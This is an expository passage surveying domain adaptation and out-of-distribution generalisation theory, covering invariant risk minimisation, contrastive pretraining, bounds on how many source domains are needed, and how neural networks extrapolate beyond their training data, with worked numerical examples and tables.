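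Class-by-class matching needs labels in every domain. Domain generalisation has them, and *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) uses them to train a network to place each example near the centre of its class in the other source domains. In unsupervised adaptation the target has no labels, so developers have to use the model's guesses, called pseudo-labels. If most guesses are right, matching can correct some of the rest. If they are reversed, as in the reversed-label example, matching doesn't help, because the guessed classes already align perfectly with the source classes even though every guess is wrong.

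### Linking domains without merging them

Adaptation may not need matching representations. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) study contrastive pretraining, which trains a network on unlabelled images from both domains. The network learns to give altered copies of the same image, such as crops or recoloured versions, similar representations and copies of different images dissimilar ones. Developers then train a classifier on the labelled source images.

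Their explanation uses sketches of clocks and butterflies as the source and photos of clocks and butterflies as the target. Cropping and recolouring sometimes make images from different classes or domains look similar, for instance when a crop shows only a curved edge. Let ρ be the strength of the link between images of the same class and domain, α the strength across domains within a class, β the strength across classes within a domain, and γ the strength when both differ. If the representation has three numbers, the training objective keeps the three strongest of the four patterns below. The strengths in the last two columns are invented for illustration.

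| Pattern | Strength | With ρ = 10, α = 3, β = 3, γ = 1 | With ρ = 10, α = 1, β = 3, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value for every image | ρ + α + β + γ | 17 | 16 |
| Separates sketches from photos | ρ + β − α − γ | 9 | 10 |
| Separates clocks from butterflies | ρ + α − β − γ | 9 | 6 |
| Separates clock sketches and butterfly photos from the other two | ρ + γ − α − β | 5 | 8 |

In the first case, the network drops the last pattern and keeps one number for the domain and another for the class. A classifier trained on sketches uses the class number, which also works for photos, even though the two domains remain completely distinguishable. In the second case, the network drops the class pattern. The classifier then has to use the last pattern, which predicts the correct class for every sketch but the wrong class for every photo.

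The method therefore works when α and β both exceed γ, meaning that altering an image is less likely to change both its class and domain than to change either one alone. Shen and colleagues prove a version of this for many classes and images, using random links between images.

Their experiments support the account. On DomainNet, a collection of photos, sketches and other kinds of picture, a domain classifier had an error of 8% on the contrastive representations and 14% on those from domain-adversarial training. Target accuracy was still about the same, at 45% and 46%. The estimated ratios α/γ and β/γ explained 78% of the variation in accuracy gains across twelve pairs of domains. On another dataset, they pretrained only on images whose domain was easiest to recognise, which removes many of the links between domains. Target accuracy fell more than with random subsets of the same size.

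This is good evidence that matching distributions is unnecessary. An assumption is still needed, because estimating α and γ requires knowing the classes of the target images. Crops and colour changes may connect sketches with photos, but developers would have to judge whether they connect clear streets with foggy ones. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) combines the two approaches, but notes that adversarial alignment can hurt when removing differences between domains distorts useful structure.

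*PAS* (Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester, 2026) scores a pretrained representation before any adaptation. For each target input, it measures the distance d₁ to the nearest source class centre and d₂ to the second nearest, then averages (d₂ − d₁)/d₂ over the target inputs. An input at distances 0.2 and 0.5 scores 0.6, and one equally far from its two nearest centres scores 0. Across four image benchmarks, the score correlated strongly with accuracy after adaptation. But it treats the nearest class as the correct one, so it would also be high for a representation that placed every target input much closer to a wrong class centre than to any other.

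### Different input formats and different label sets

For the thermal camera (target C), developers need separate functions to map colour images and thermal images into one representation. This makes a wrong alignment easier, because the two functions can vary independently. Separate functions also don't solve the problem of label shift, since *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* proves the same lower bound when source and target have different feature extractors.

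Paired data can show which inputs from two domains share a label, even when that label is unknown. For example, a colour image and a thermal image of the same street, taken at the same moment, have the same correct label. Giving them similar representations is therefore safe, which is a strong reason to prefer methods that use paired views of each scene, such as AnyThermal, to methods that align unpaired collections.

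When inputs are named measurements, the ones that two domains share can link them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Multi-output Gaussian Convolution Process with Domain Adaptation*, predict the density of ceramic products from two manufacturing processes. Density depends on temperature and pressure in dry pressing, and on temperature and the proportion of solids in additive manufacturing. If pressing is the source, the method averages out pressure, which the target lacks, and extends the source data along the solids dimension, so that both processes have the same inputs. Wang and colleagues require at least one common input and say that there would otherwise be nothing to transfer. Their model can also give an unhelpful source no weight, which matters because a shared measurement may affect density differently in each process.

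In universal adaptation, either domain may also have classes that the other lacks, and developers don't know in advance which ones. Full alignment is then bound to cause mistakes. If 20% of the target images show electric scooters and the source has none, matching the distributions forces the scooters' features to overlap with those of bicycles, pedestrians or other source classes.

In *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation*, Li, Pu and colleagues (2026) align only the classes that both domains share. Their method gradually sorts target images into common and unknown classes, starting with the ones it is most confident about, and gives the common ones pseudo-labels. It then reduces the difference between source and target in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, alternating between updating the classifier and re-estimating that difference. They derive the procedure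 from an upper bound on the target error, but several terms in the bound depend on the true target labels, and the method fills these in with its own guesses. A confident mistake about which classes are common can therefore make the estimated bound lower than the true one.

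## What must be assumed when the target is never seen?

Developers who have no target data cannot look for features that the source and target share. They have to use labelled data from several sources and assume that something these sources have in common will also hold in the target.

Yang and colleagues prove that some such assumption is necessary, however simple the models are. Among any three different yes/no classifiers on an infinite input space, at least two agree on each input, so some pair must agree on infinitely many inputs. If all the training data come from those inputs, no amount of data will show which classifier of the pair is right. A guarantee therefore depends on how the training domains relate to the other domains as well as on the class of models.

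### Stable relations and stable frequencies

The most influential assumption is that some features keep the same relation to the label in every domain. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) illustrates it with a classifier for cows and camels. Most cows are photographed on grass and most camels on sand, so a network can learn to label green landscapes as cows, and then fail on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 90% of the cows stand on grass in one and 80% in the other. This difference suggests that the background is unreliable.

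Domain-adversarial training and similar methods would look for features with the same distribution in both countries, which can lead to the wrong choice. The figures in the table below are invented. Cows make up half of the animals in country 1 and a quarter in country 2. In country 1, 10% of camels are on grass, compared with 40% in country 2. Shape always identifies the animal.

| Feature | Photographs that have it (country 1, country 2) | Of those, photographs of cows (country 1, country 2) |
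|---|---|---|
| Cow shape | 50%, 25% | 100%, 100% |
| Green background | 50%, 50% | 90%, 40% |

Matching distributions would keep the green background, which is equally common in both countries, and discard the shape, because cows are rarer in country 2. Requiring a stable relation to the label would do the opposite.

With unlimited data, ordinary training would also choose the shape here, because it predicts the label perfectly and the background does not. Arjovsky blames failures of this kind on limited data and on large networks that can fit them in many ways. He also gives an example where ordinary training fails even with unlimited data, written as a structural equation model, a list of rules that generate each variable from others:

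X₁ ← μ + noise

Y ← X₁ + noise

X₂ ← βY + noise

The noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. The task is to predict Y from its cause X₁ and its effect X₂. The values of μ and β differ between domains.

Suppose two sources have β = 10 and β = 20, and μ is 0 everywhere. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both gives the prediction 0.18X₁ + 0.054X₂, with a mean squared error of 0.18. Predicting with X₁ alone gives an error of 1, so ordinary training looks much better. But in a target with β = −10, the error of the trained predictor is 4.2, and with β = −200 it is about 277, while the error of X₁ alone is still 1.

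Now let μ be 1 in the first source and 2 in the second, as when the share of cows varies. Matching distributions rules out X₁, because its mean differs. The only linear combination with the same distribution in both sources is X₂ − 30X₁ (or a multiple of it). It tends to fall as Y rises in the first source and to rise with Y in the second, so it is useless for prediction. Yet the best prediction of Y from X₁ is X₁ itself in both sources.

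Labels in every source protect against one failure of adaptation. In *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) construct two sources whose labels are reversed after alignment. Unlike in the earlier reversed-label example, the reversal shows up as errors on the sources. Source labels still cannot show whether the target follows the same labelling rule. Zhang and colleagues use the term "adaptivity gap" for the error that a source's labelling rule makes in the target. This gap cannot be estimated without target data.

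### Invariant risk minimisation

Let Φ be a representation and w a classifier that uses it. Φ gives an invariant predictor if a single w has the lowest possible loss in every source. For squared or cross-entropy loss, and if w can be any function, this means the expected label given the representation is the same in all sources, wherever their representations overlap. In the equation example with μ = 0, the best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ is 1 in both sources. The best coefficient for X₂ alone is about 0.10 in one source and 0.05 in the other, so X₂ does not give an invariant predictor.

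The test cannot detect a problem where representations from different domains do not overlap. For example, a representation that recorded each photograph's country along with its background would pass, because none of its values would occur in both countries.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total loss:

min over Φ, w of Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin_{w′} R_e(w′∘Φ) for every source e

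Here R_e is the average loss on source e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. This problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains another minimisation. Arjovsky therefore proposes a simpler objective for training a network f:

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + ν · (d/dw R_e(w·f) at w = 1)² ]

The derivative measures whether multiplying the network's outputs by a constant would reduce the loss on source e. If it would, f is not optimal there and the objective adds a penalty, weighted by ν. In the equation example, the ordinary predictor would do better in the source with β = 10 if its outputs were 1.5 times as large, and in the source with β = 20 if they were 0.84 times as large. The two derivatives cancel out in ordinary training, but the penalty uses their squares, which cannot cancel. For the predictor X₁, both derivatives are 0.

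Arjovsky also proves a bound on the target loss. The bound is small if the relation between representation and label is nearly the same in every possible domain and the source loss is small at every value the representation can take. Developers cannot fully check either condition, because the target may produce representation values that no source does.

### How many sources does invariance need?

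With too few sources, an unstable feature can look stable. In the equation example, training on the two sources does not guarantee that IRM works for every β, although Arjovsky writes that it does. The predictor −0.80X₁ + 0.060X₂ also passes the invariance test in both sources and has exactly the same total loss as X₁, but its error is 8.3 in a target with β = −10. A third source with any other value of β would rule it out.

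His general theorem for linear problems requires more than d − r + d/r sources that differ enough from each other, where d is the number of input features and r is the rank of the representation (the number of independent combinations of the inputs it keeps). For 100 features, that is more than 199 sources at rank 1 and more than 100 at rank 10. Two sources are almost always enough in a narrower family of problems that includes Colored MNIST, where the label is binary and the input combines a discrete cause of the label with a binary effect of it.

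In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found that IRM for linear classification has a sharp threshold in the number of source domains. In their model, each feature's average value depends on the label. For a given label, this average is the same in all domains for the invariant features but varies between domains for the d_e environmental features. With unlimited data from each source, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more than d_e sources. Otherwise, it uses environmental features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower source loss than the best invariant one.

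Suppose, for example, that there are two environmental features, greenness and cloud cover, each with a variance of 1 within a class. Their averages for cows are 3 and 1 in the first source and 1 and 3 in the second, and the camel averages are the negatives of these. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both sources, so it passes the test. In a target where both features average −2 for cows, the sum averages −4, so a classifier using it would mistake cows for camels. A third source with cow averages of 2 and −1 would show that the sum is unstable, because it would average 1 there. For images, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect far more environmental features than sources.

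Their result for nonlinear problems is worse for IRM. They construct a predictor that comes close to minimising the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on the training domains. In any domain whose environmental averages are far enough from those of the training domains, it makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model on nearly all inputs. If the environmental features have the opposite relation to the label there, its accuracy is close to 0. To prevent this, the training domains would have to roughly cover the possible domains, which IRM was supposed to make unnecessary. The objective permits such a predictor, but the result does not show that training would find it.

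### Overlap returns for the features that matter

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) show in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that linear classification needs a further assumption, however many sources there are. In their model, the label depends only on which side of a flat boundary the invariant features fall, apart from random labelling errors at a fixed rate. For the cows and camels, the invariant features would describe the animal's shape, while "spurious" features, such as the background, may be related to the label differently in each domain.

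Suppose two numbers describe an animal's shape. In every source, all cows lie within 1 unit of the point (2, 0) and all camels within 1 unit of (−2, 0), and the true boundary is a straight line through the origin. Any such line tilted less than 60 degrees from the vertical separates the two groups. An animal at (1, 2) is a cow if the boundary is vertical and a camel if it is tilted 45 degrees clockwise. More sources with the same two groups would not show which line is the true boundary. Ahuja and colleagues prove more generally that if the sources leave a gap between the classes and targets may have any invariant features, every deterministic algorithm fails on some target.

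Linear regression avoids this problem because a numerical label carries more information than a yes/no label, which shows only which side of the boundary z is on. If Y = 3z exactly, labels for z between 0 and 1 determine the slope, and the assumption of a straight line extends the prediction to z = 100.

Classification needs the extra assumption that every value of the invariant features in a target also occurs in at least one source. This is the overlap condition applied only to the invariant features instead of the whole input. Fog images fail the original condition but could still meet the narrower one if a pedestrian in fog has a shape that also occurs in clear images. The narrower condition is harder to check because developers don't know which features are invariant. They also have no target images, which they would need to train a domain classifier.

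Even with this overlap, IRM can fail. Suppose a shape feature and a background feature are each 0 or 1 in the sources. Shape always equals the label, and background usually does. A classifier that answers 1 whenever shape + 0.5 × background is above 0.75 is right on all four combinations. It is therefore optimal in every source, so it passes the invariance test however many such sources are added. If the background feature is 5 in the target, the classifier answers 1 for every input, including those where shape is 0.

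To discourage this, Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which selects the predictor whose output has the lowest entropy, a measure of how varied the output is. In practice they penalise the variance of the output. A predictor that uses the background needlessly has more varied outputs than one that uses only the shape, so it gets a larger penalty. The table gives their results for linear problems. In the classification rows, the label depends only on the invariant features, and the sources leave a gap between the classes.

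| Problem | What the sources cover | Ordinary training | IRM | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Only some values of the invariant features | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Classification | All values of the invariant features, but not of the spurious ones | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Classification | All combinations of both | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
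| Regression, with a spurious feature that carries extra information about the label | No coverage needed, but more than 2d sources | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The success in the second row also requires that, in the sources, the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus noise.

Most image datasets probably belong in the classification rows, because annotators label what an object is and ignore its background. Colored MNIST is an exception because its designers corrupted some labels at random, so colour predicts the recorded label better than the digit does. IRM did far better than ordinary training on that version, but no better on a version without the corruption.

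In a synthetic classification test with three sources, ordinary training had 42% error and IRM had 45%, and adding the bottleneck reduced both to 0%. With six sources and the bottleneck, ordinary training had 2% error but IRM had 43%. The theorem describes the best solution to the objective, which training does not always find.

### Mixtures of sources and beyond

Robust optimisation makes an assumption about which targets can occur instead of about features. It minimises the largest source error,

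min_h max_e ε_e(h)

The error on a mixture of sources is a weighted average of the source errors, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A detector that gets 5% of day images and 15% of night images wrong has an error of at most 15% on any mixture of the two, but this bound doesn't cover images taken in fog.

Arjovsky shows that, under mild conditions, the robust optimisation solution is a first-order stationary point of some weighted average of the source losses. In the equation example, minimising any such average over the sources with β = 10 and β = 20 gives X₂ a positive coefficient. Robust optimisation therefore works for β between 10 and 20 but fails badly when β is negative.

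In classification, it does not help to protect against a larger set of targets, such as every distribution whose density is close to the source's by a measure like the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Arjovsky cites a 2018 result by Hu and colleagues that ranking classifiers by their worst error over such a set gives the same order as ranking them by source error. The set permits so many kinds of change that the best protection is to make few errors on the source.

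*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* extends the guarantee to targets outside the mixtures. The target loss is at most the loss on any chosen mixture plus L times the Wasserstein distance from that mixture to the target. This distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and L limits how fast the loss can change as features change. To justify its training method, the paper then bounds the shift in features by an alignment loss plus two other terms, one of which is the diameter of the feature space. But the shift can never exceed that diameter, so the inequality would hold whatever the alignment loss was, and it doesn't show that reducing the alignment loss reduces the shift.

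Risk extrapolation assumes that targets will differ from the sources in the same ways that the sources differ from each other, but to a greater degree. One version allows negative weights in the mixture. With weights of 1.5 on night and −0.5 on day, the detector's extrapolated error is 1.5 × 15% − 0.5 × 5% = 20%, and the method minimises the largest such error. Another version penalises the variance of the source errors. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe it as one of several alternatives to IRM.

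The variance penalty does not solve the equation example. The predictor 0.20X₁ + 0.060X₂ has an error of 0.20 on both sources, so it incurs no penalty and scores better than X₁, whose error is 1 on both. In a target with β = −10, its error is 4.5. The method can also penalise a correct predictor when one domain is noisier. If the noise in Y had variance 4 in one source, X₁ would have errors of 1 and 4. IRM would not penalise this difference, because X₁ would still be the best prediction of Y from X₁ in each source. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their negative results also apply to risk extrapolation.

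### How much more can features vary?

Features are unlikely to be perfectly stable in practice, so Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) ask in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* how much a feature's variation can grow between the source domains and all possible domains. A feature's variation V is the largest distance between its distributions in any two domains, within a single class. Its informativeness is how well it separates the classes.

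*HYPO (2024)* restates their definition. An expansion function s is an increasing function with s(0) = 0 and s(x) ≥ x, which approaches 0 as x does. A problem is learnable if some expansion function s and some threshold δ satisfy

V(feature, all domains) ≤ s(V(feature, sources))

for every feature whose informativeness in the sources is at least δ. If s(x) = 3x, for example, an informative feature that varies by 0.1 between the sources can vary by at most 0.3 between any two domains. Because s(0) = 0, a feature that is perfectly stable across the sources must be stable everywhere.

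The sum of greenness and cloud cover breaks this rule because its distribution within each class is the same in both sources but different in the target. If the threshold is low enough to include this feature, no expansion function exists, and the problem is not learnable from those two sources.

Ye and colleagues prove error bounds that depend mainly on the expansion function s. They also derive a way to choose between trained models without target data, which beat the baselines they tried. The framework makes the assumption precise but no easier to verify, because s describes domains developers have not seen and they cannot estimate it from the sources.

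### How many domains are enough?

Another line of theory makes assumptions about the domains and the classifier class, without assuming that any particular feature is stable. Dwork and colleagues (2025) assume that the source and future target domains are drawn at random from one distribution over domains, and that some classifier in the class has an acceptable error, say 30%, on all of them. The learner picks the classifier that minimises the highest error on any source domain.

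Ordinary training can fail when the target is never seen. Suppose one classifier has 30% error on every domain, while another has 0% on half of the domains and 50% on the rest. Ordinary training selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%.

The reasoning is simplest with a finite number of classifiers, say 1,000. A classifier counts as bad here if its error exceeds the limit on more than 10% of domains. A bad classifier has a probability below 0.9ⁿ of staying within the limit on n random sources. The probability that any bad classifier does so is therefore below 1,000 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 94. So 94 sources are enough if developers have enough data from each one to measure the classifiers' errors accurately.

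Most classes of classifiers are infinite, so Dwork and colleagues replace the number of classifiers with a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. Let τ be the error limit and α a margin. The dimension is the size of the largest set of domains such that, for every way of splitting the set into two groups, some classifier has an error below τ − α on every domain in one group and above τ on every domain in the other. If the dimension is D, the share of domains on which the chosen classifier's error exceeds τ shrinks as D/n, up to logarithmic factors. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in general. D is at most about the VC dimension times log(1/α), but it can be far smaller, and it is 1 if all the domains are similar enough.

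These numbers are discouraging because current benchmarks typically provide three sources. The guarantee also allows complete failure on a small share of domains. If fog makes up 5% of the domains and the allowed share is 10%, the detector could miss every pedestrian in fog.

Adding sources can also reduce the number of examples needed from each. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a requirement of the form a/E + b examples per source, where E is the number of sources. If a were 2,000 and b were 300, two sources would need 1,300 examples each, and a hundred would need 320. The derivation drops a positive term, so reaching the stated accuracy can take up to twice as many examples.

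Zheng also bounds the target error, with a term for the distance between the sources and the targets. This term does not shrink as data or sources accumulate, and developers can't estimate it. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound is vacuous once the average distance reaches about 0.35, out of a maximum of 0.83. The paper's conclusion that learning within the sources governs performance outside them therefore holds only if the targets are already close to the sources.

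*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* used PACS and two other image benchmarks to test the effect of adding sources. It trained the same kind of network on one, two and three sources, and on six made by mixing the feature statistics of pairs of real sources. The gap between target error and average training error usually shrank with more sources. However, the results fluctuated when photos were the target in PACS, and the number of sources mattered less when clip art was the target in another benchmark. The gap also shrinks if the training error rises, which is likely when one network has to fit more kinds of image, so a smaller gap is only indirect evidence of a better model.

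## What do neural networks predict outside their training support?

Training data alone do not determine the labels of inputs that the source distribution cannot produce, but a trained network still makes a prediction for each of them. Simple networks tend to extend the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while image and text models often move towards one fixed prediction. Neither pattern is reliable, and two networks that are equally accurate on the source can make very different predictions outside it.

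### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the underlying problem in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far was green, and so also grue. The same observations therefore support two incompatible predictions about emeralds in 2031.

Goodman argued that whether "grue" seems needlessly complicated, which is the usual objection to it, depends on vocabulary. If a culture's basic words were "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue until 2030 and green afterwards, its speakers could express "green" only as "grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards", so "green" would seem contrived to them.

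Aaronson and colleagues restate the riddle with their cat and dog photos, where a rule that swaps its answers when the red pixel turns yellow plays the part of "grue". A network can represent this rule almost as easily as the ordinary one, and one could even design a class of models in which it is the simpler of the two. Whether extrapolation succeeds therefore depends on which rules the learning algorithm prefers by default, even after we fix the data, the target and the class of models. (The answer that Aaronson and colleagues give is a preference for rules that use few features, which the next section covers.)

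### Infinitely many examples can leave the rule open

A very large training set does not necessarily help. Yang and colleagues prove two results for yes/no classifiers on a countably infinite input space, such as all strings of text, when the true rule is one of the candidates.

If the source gives every input a positive probability and there are finitely many candidates, some sample size is enough whichever candidate is true and whatever the target distribution is. Any two candidates disagree on some input, and the source will eventually produce one. Let α be the smallest probability that the source assigns to the disagreements between any two of M candidates. The probability that n examples miss at least one pair's disagreements is at most

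M(M − 1)(1 − α)ⁿ

With three candidates and α = 1%, this falls below 5% at n = 477. If α is one in a million, it takes about 4.8 million examples.

The guarantee can fail when the source omits some inputs, even if it still covers infinitely many. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and the candidate rules are "multiple of 4", "multiple of 4 or odd" and "never". If the source produces only even numbers, the first two rules give every training example the same label, but they disagree on every odd number. If odd numbers make up half of the target, then by the argument from two labellings, any learner has an error of at least 25% under one of these two rules.

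The earlier argument about three classifiers shows that every class of three or more classifiers has a source of this kind. Yang and colleagues add that if the target gives every input a positive probability, then for every learner and every sample size, some candidate in the class makes the learner's error exceed a fixed ε with probability at least 1/2. This ε can be tiny if the target rarely produces the inputs on which the candidates differ.

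Under the theorem, a source with gaps can still be enough. If the only candidate rules were "multiple of 4" and "never", one labelled multiple of 4 would identify the correct rule, even if the source contained no odd numbers.

### Straight lines beyond the data

A ReLU unit, a common building block of neural networks, computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). With a single input x, its output has one bend, with a flat line on one side and a sloped line on the other. A simple network adds up many of these outputs, so its prediction is a straight line beyond the last bend.

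Suppose a piecewise-linear network has learned x² between −1 and 1, and matches it exactly at its hinges (−0.5, 0 and 0.5) and at both ends. Its last piece rises from 0.25 at x = 0.5 to 1 at x = 1, a slope of 1.5, so at x = 3 it predicts 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4. The correct answer is 9. With more hinges, the slope at the edge approaches 2, but the prediction only approaches 5. A hinge beyond 1 could bend the line upwards, but it would not change the training error, so training does not determine where to put it.

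Any ReLU network eventually becomes linear as the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, because the network has finitely many linear pieces. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that this happens quickly for two-layer networks with infinite width and infinitely small training steps. Training such a network is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. At distance t from the origin, the slope differs from a constant by an amount proportional to 1/t. The constant can vary with direction. For a network trained on x², the slope with respect to x is positive on the right and negative on the left.

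Ordinary networks also tend to make nearly linear predictions outside their training range. Xu and colleagues trained networks on inputs between -1 and 1 in every dimension, using more than 2,000 combinations of target function, data and settings. For each combination, they drew 5,000 random directions, collected 100 predictions along each one from the edge of the training range outwards, and fitted a straight line. In more than 96% of cases, the line explained over 99% of the variation. A line fitted to a square function over a similar range would explain only about 95%, so the test can distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve.

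The networks failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings, they could extrapolate a sum of absolute values, because it is linear in every direction from the origin.

A straight-line continuation is right for a linear target function, but the training data must still cover every direction. Xu and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, the idealised network recovers the function everywhere as the data grow. Linear regression can recover y = 3x from positive inputs alone, but a ReLU network trained on the same inputs may have a different slope on the negative side. In the experiments, errors rose sharply when some features were always positive, always negative or constant in training.

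Networks with different activation functions extrapolate differently. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) trained three networks on two years of data on soil consolidation, the gradual compression of soil under a load, and extended the predictions to ten years. All three fitted the training period to within about 2 to 3 mm. After that, the ReLU network's predictions grew in a straight line, with a typical error of 104 mm. The predictions of the tanh and sigmoid networks, whose units have outputs that level off, flattened too early, with an error of 32 mm.

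Layer normalisation has a similar levelling effect. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the values doesn't change the result. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the predictions grow without limit. With one such layer anywhere in the network, the average prediction over random starting weights stays bounded for every training set.

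They also trained small networks to predict a structural property of proteins and tested them on proteins with larger surface areas than any in training. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation in these proteins, and networks without it explained 31%. Within the training range, the figures were close, at 60% and 58%. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that bounded predictions are not always better. If the true relation is y = 3x, for example, predictions that level off outside the training range will be wrong.

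Straight-line growth makes classifiers falsely confident. A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the differences between scores into probabilities. If the gap between two scores grows by 2 per unit of distance, it grows by 10 over five units, which is enough to turn an even guess into 99.995% confidence. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cites a proof by Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident far from their data. It also measured a network built from GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, and found that the output diverged on both sides, even though each unit is flat on one side.

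### Networks built for the task

Some networks do extrapolate on nonlinear tasks, and Xu and colleagues use graph neural networks to explain why. These networks process graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as road maps, and repeatedly update each node's representation from those of its neighbours. Earlier work had found that some graph neural networks could compute shortest paths on much larger graphs than they had trained on.

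The classic Bellman–Ford algorithm computes the distance d to a node u by repeating

d(u) ← min over neighbours v of [d(v) + w(v, u)]

where w is the length of the edge. If one neighbour is at distance 4 along an edge of length 5 and another at distance 7 along an edge of length 1, the new distance is min(9, 8) = 8. A graph network that takes the minimum over neighbours has to learn only the addition inside the brackets, which is linear and so extrapolates to longer roads. Most graph networks add up their neighbours' contributions instead. Their learned parts must then imitate the minimum, which is not linear, and the imitation breaks down outside the training range.

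The experiments fitted this account. On shortest paths, networks that took minimums extrapolated well to new graph sizes, structures and edge lengths, while those that took sums did not. Likewise, networks that took maximums extrapolated better than those that took sums when finding the largest number of connections at any node in a graph. The choice mattered much less within the training range, so ordinary validation would reveal little of the difference.

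Changing the input can also improve extrapolation. To predict the motion of bodies under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave the network an extra feature for each pair of bodies, based on Newton's law: mass times the separation vector, divided by the cube of the distance. The feature added no information, but it left the network only linear steps to learn, and predictions for unseen masses and distances improved. In each case, the improvement relied on a person's knowledge of the task that the data could not supply.

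### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different habit in networks with high-dimensional inputs. As inputs become less familiar, predictions often approach the best constant answer, the one that minimises the average training loss when the model must ignore its input:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here L is the loss and yᵢ are the N training labels. For squared error, f* is the average label, and for ordinary classification, it is the share of each class in the training data.

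"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" reports tests of image and text models on eight datasets with three loss functions. A domain classifier measured how unfamiliar the inputs were. As the shift grew, the models' predictions generally moved closer to f*, the constant prediction that minimises training loss. The Amazon results include only new reviews that the model misclassified, which may exaggerate the pattern there, since models are often less confident when they are wrong.

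Kang and colleagues' explanation is that trained weights respond strongly to a narrow set of patterns. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns poorly, so their representations shrink as they pass through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the network's bias terms, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When they set a late representation to zero, the output came close to f*.

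A constant answer is cautious only if the training loss makes it so. If 5% of the cut-outs used to train a pedestrian detector show a pedestrian, a detector that drifts towards a constant answer in fog approaches a 5% probability of a pedestrian, which amounts to "no pedestrian". Kang and colleagues trained models to predict the reward for each answer, which was +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a model that drifts towards these averages declines, because declining has a higher reward. On four image datasets, these models declined more often as the shift grew, and their advantage in average reward over standard classifiers, which almost never declined, also grew.

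There are exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier moved its predictions further from the constant. Speckled noise on face photos did the same to an age-prediction model, which predicted higher ages, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles.

This drift need not contradict the straight lines, because the two experiments moved inputs in different ways. Xu and colleagues made the numbers larger, whereas a blurred or noisy photo keeps its pixel values in the usual range but combines them unusually. Ziomek and colleagues add that two inputs with very many dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, and that the similarity measure of a wide ReLU network is then nearly constant unless the inputs are very large. I therefore expect a small model that predicts an electric car's range to follow a straight line at 35 degrees, and a detector in fog to give something closer to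 a constant, though the face photos show that the second expectation can fail.

### Equally good in training, far apart beyond it

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, measured how much models that fit the same training range can differ outside it. They gave some models the raw inputs and others inputs transformed to suit the task. The errors below are average absolute errors as a percentage of the average size of the true values, so always predicting 0 would give an error of 100%.

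| Task | Network on raw inputs, within training range | Same, beyond it | Network on suitable features, beyond it | Linear regression on suitable features, beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin x, from −π to π, then up to 3π | 0.3% | 155.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| x², from 1 to 2, then up to 10 | 1.2% | 85.1% | 83.3% | 3.2% |
| Orbital periods of planets, from close to wide orbits | 6.9% | 79.0% | 60.9% | 3.8% |
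| Rates of a simulated chemical reaction | 0.5% | 24.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |

In the first row, the suitable features were sin x and cos x. Inputs beyond π have the same feature values as inputs in the training range, so the transformation creates the overlap that the raw inputs lack. The error of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, fell from 226.2% to 0.1% with these features and no change to its weights. This is a lopsided comparison because one of the features is the target itself.

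The map is correct only if the function is periodic. A degree-nine polynomial stays within about 1% of sin x over the whole training range, then diverges rapidly from it outside that range. The same predictions have an error of 99.8% when measured against that polynomial.

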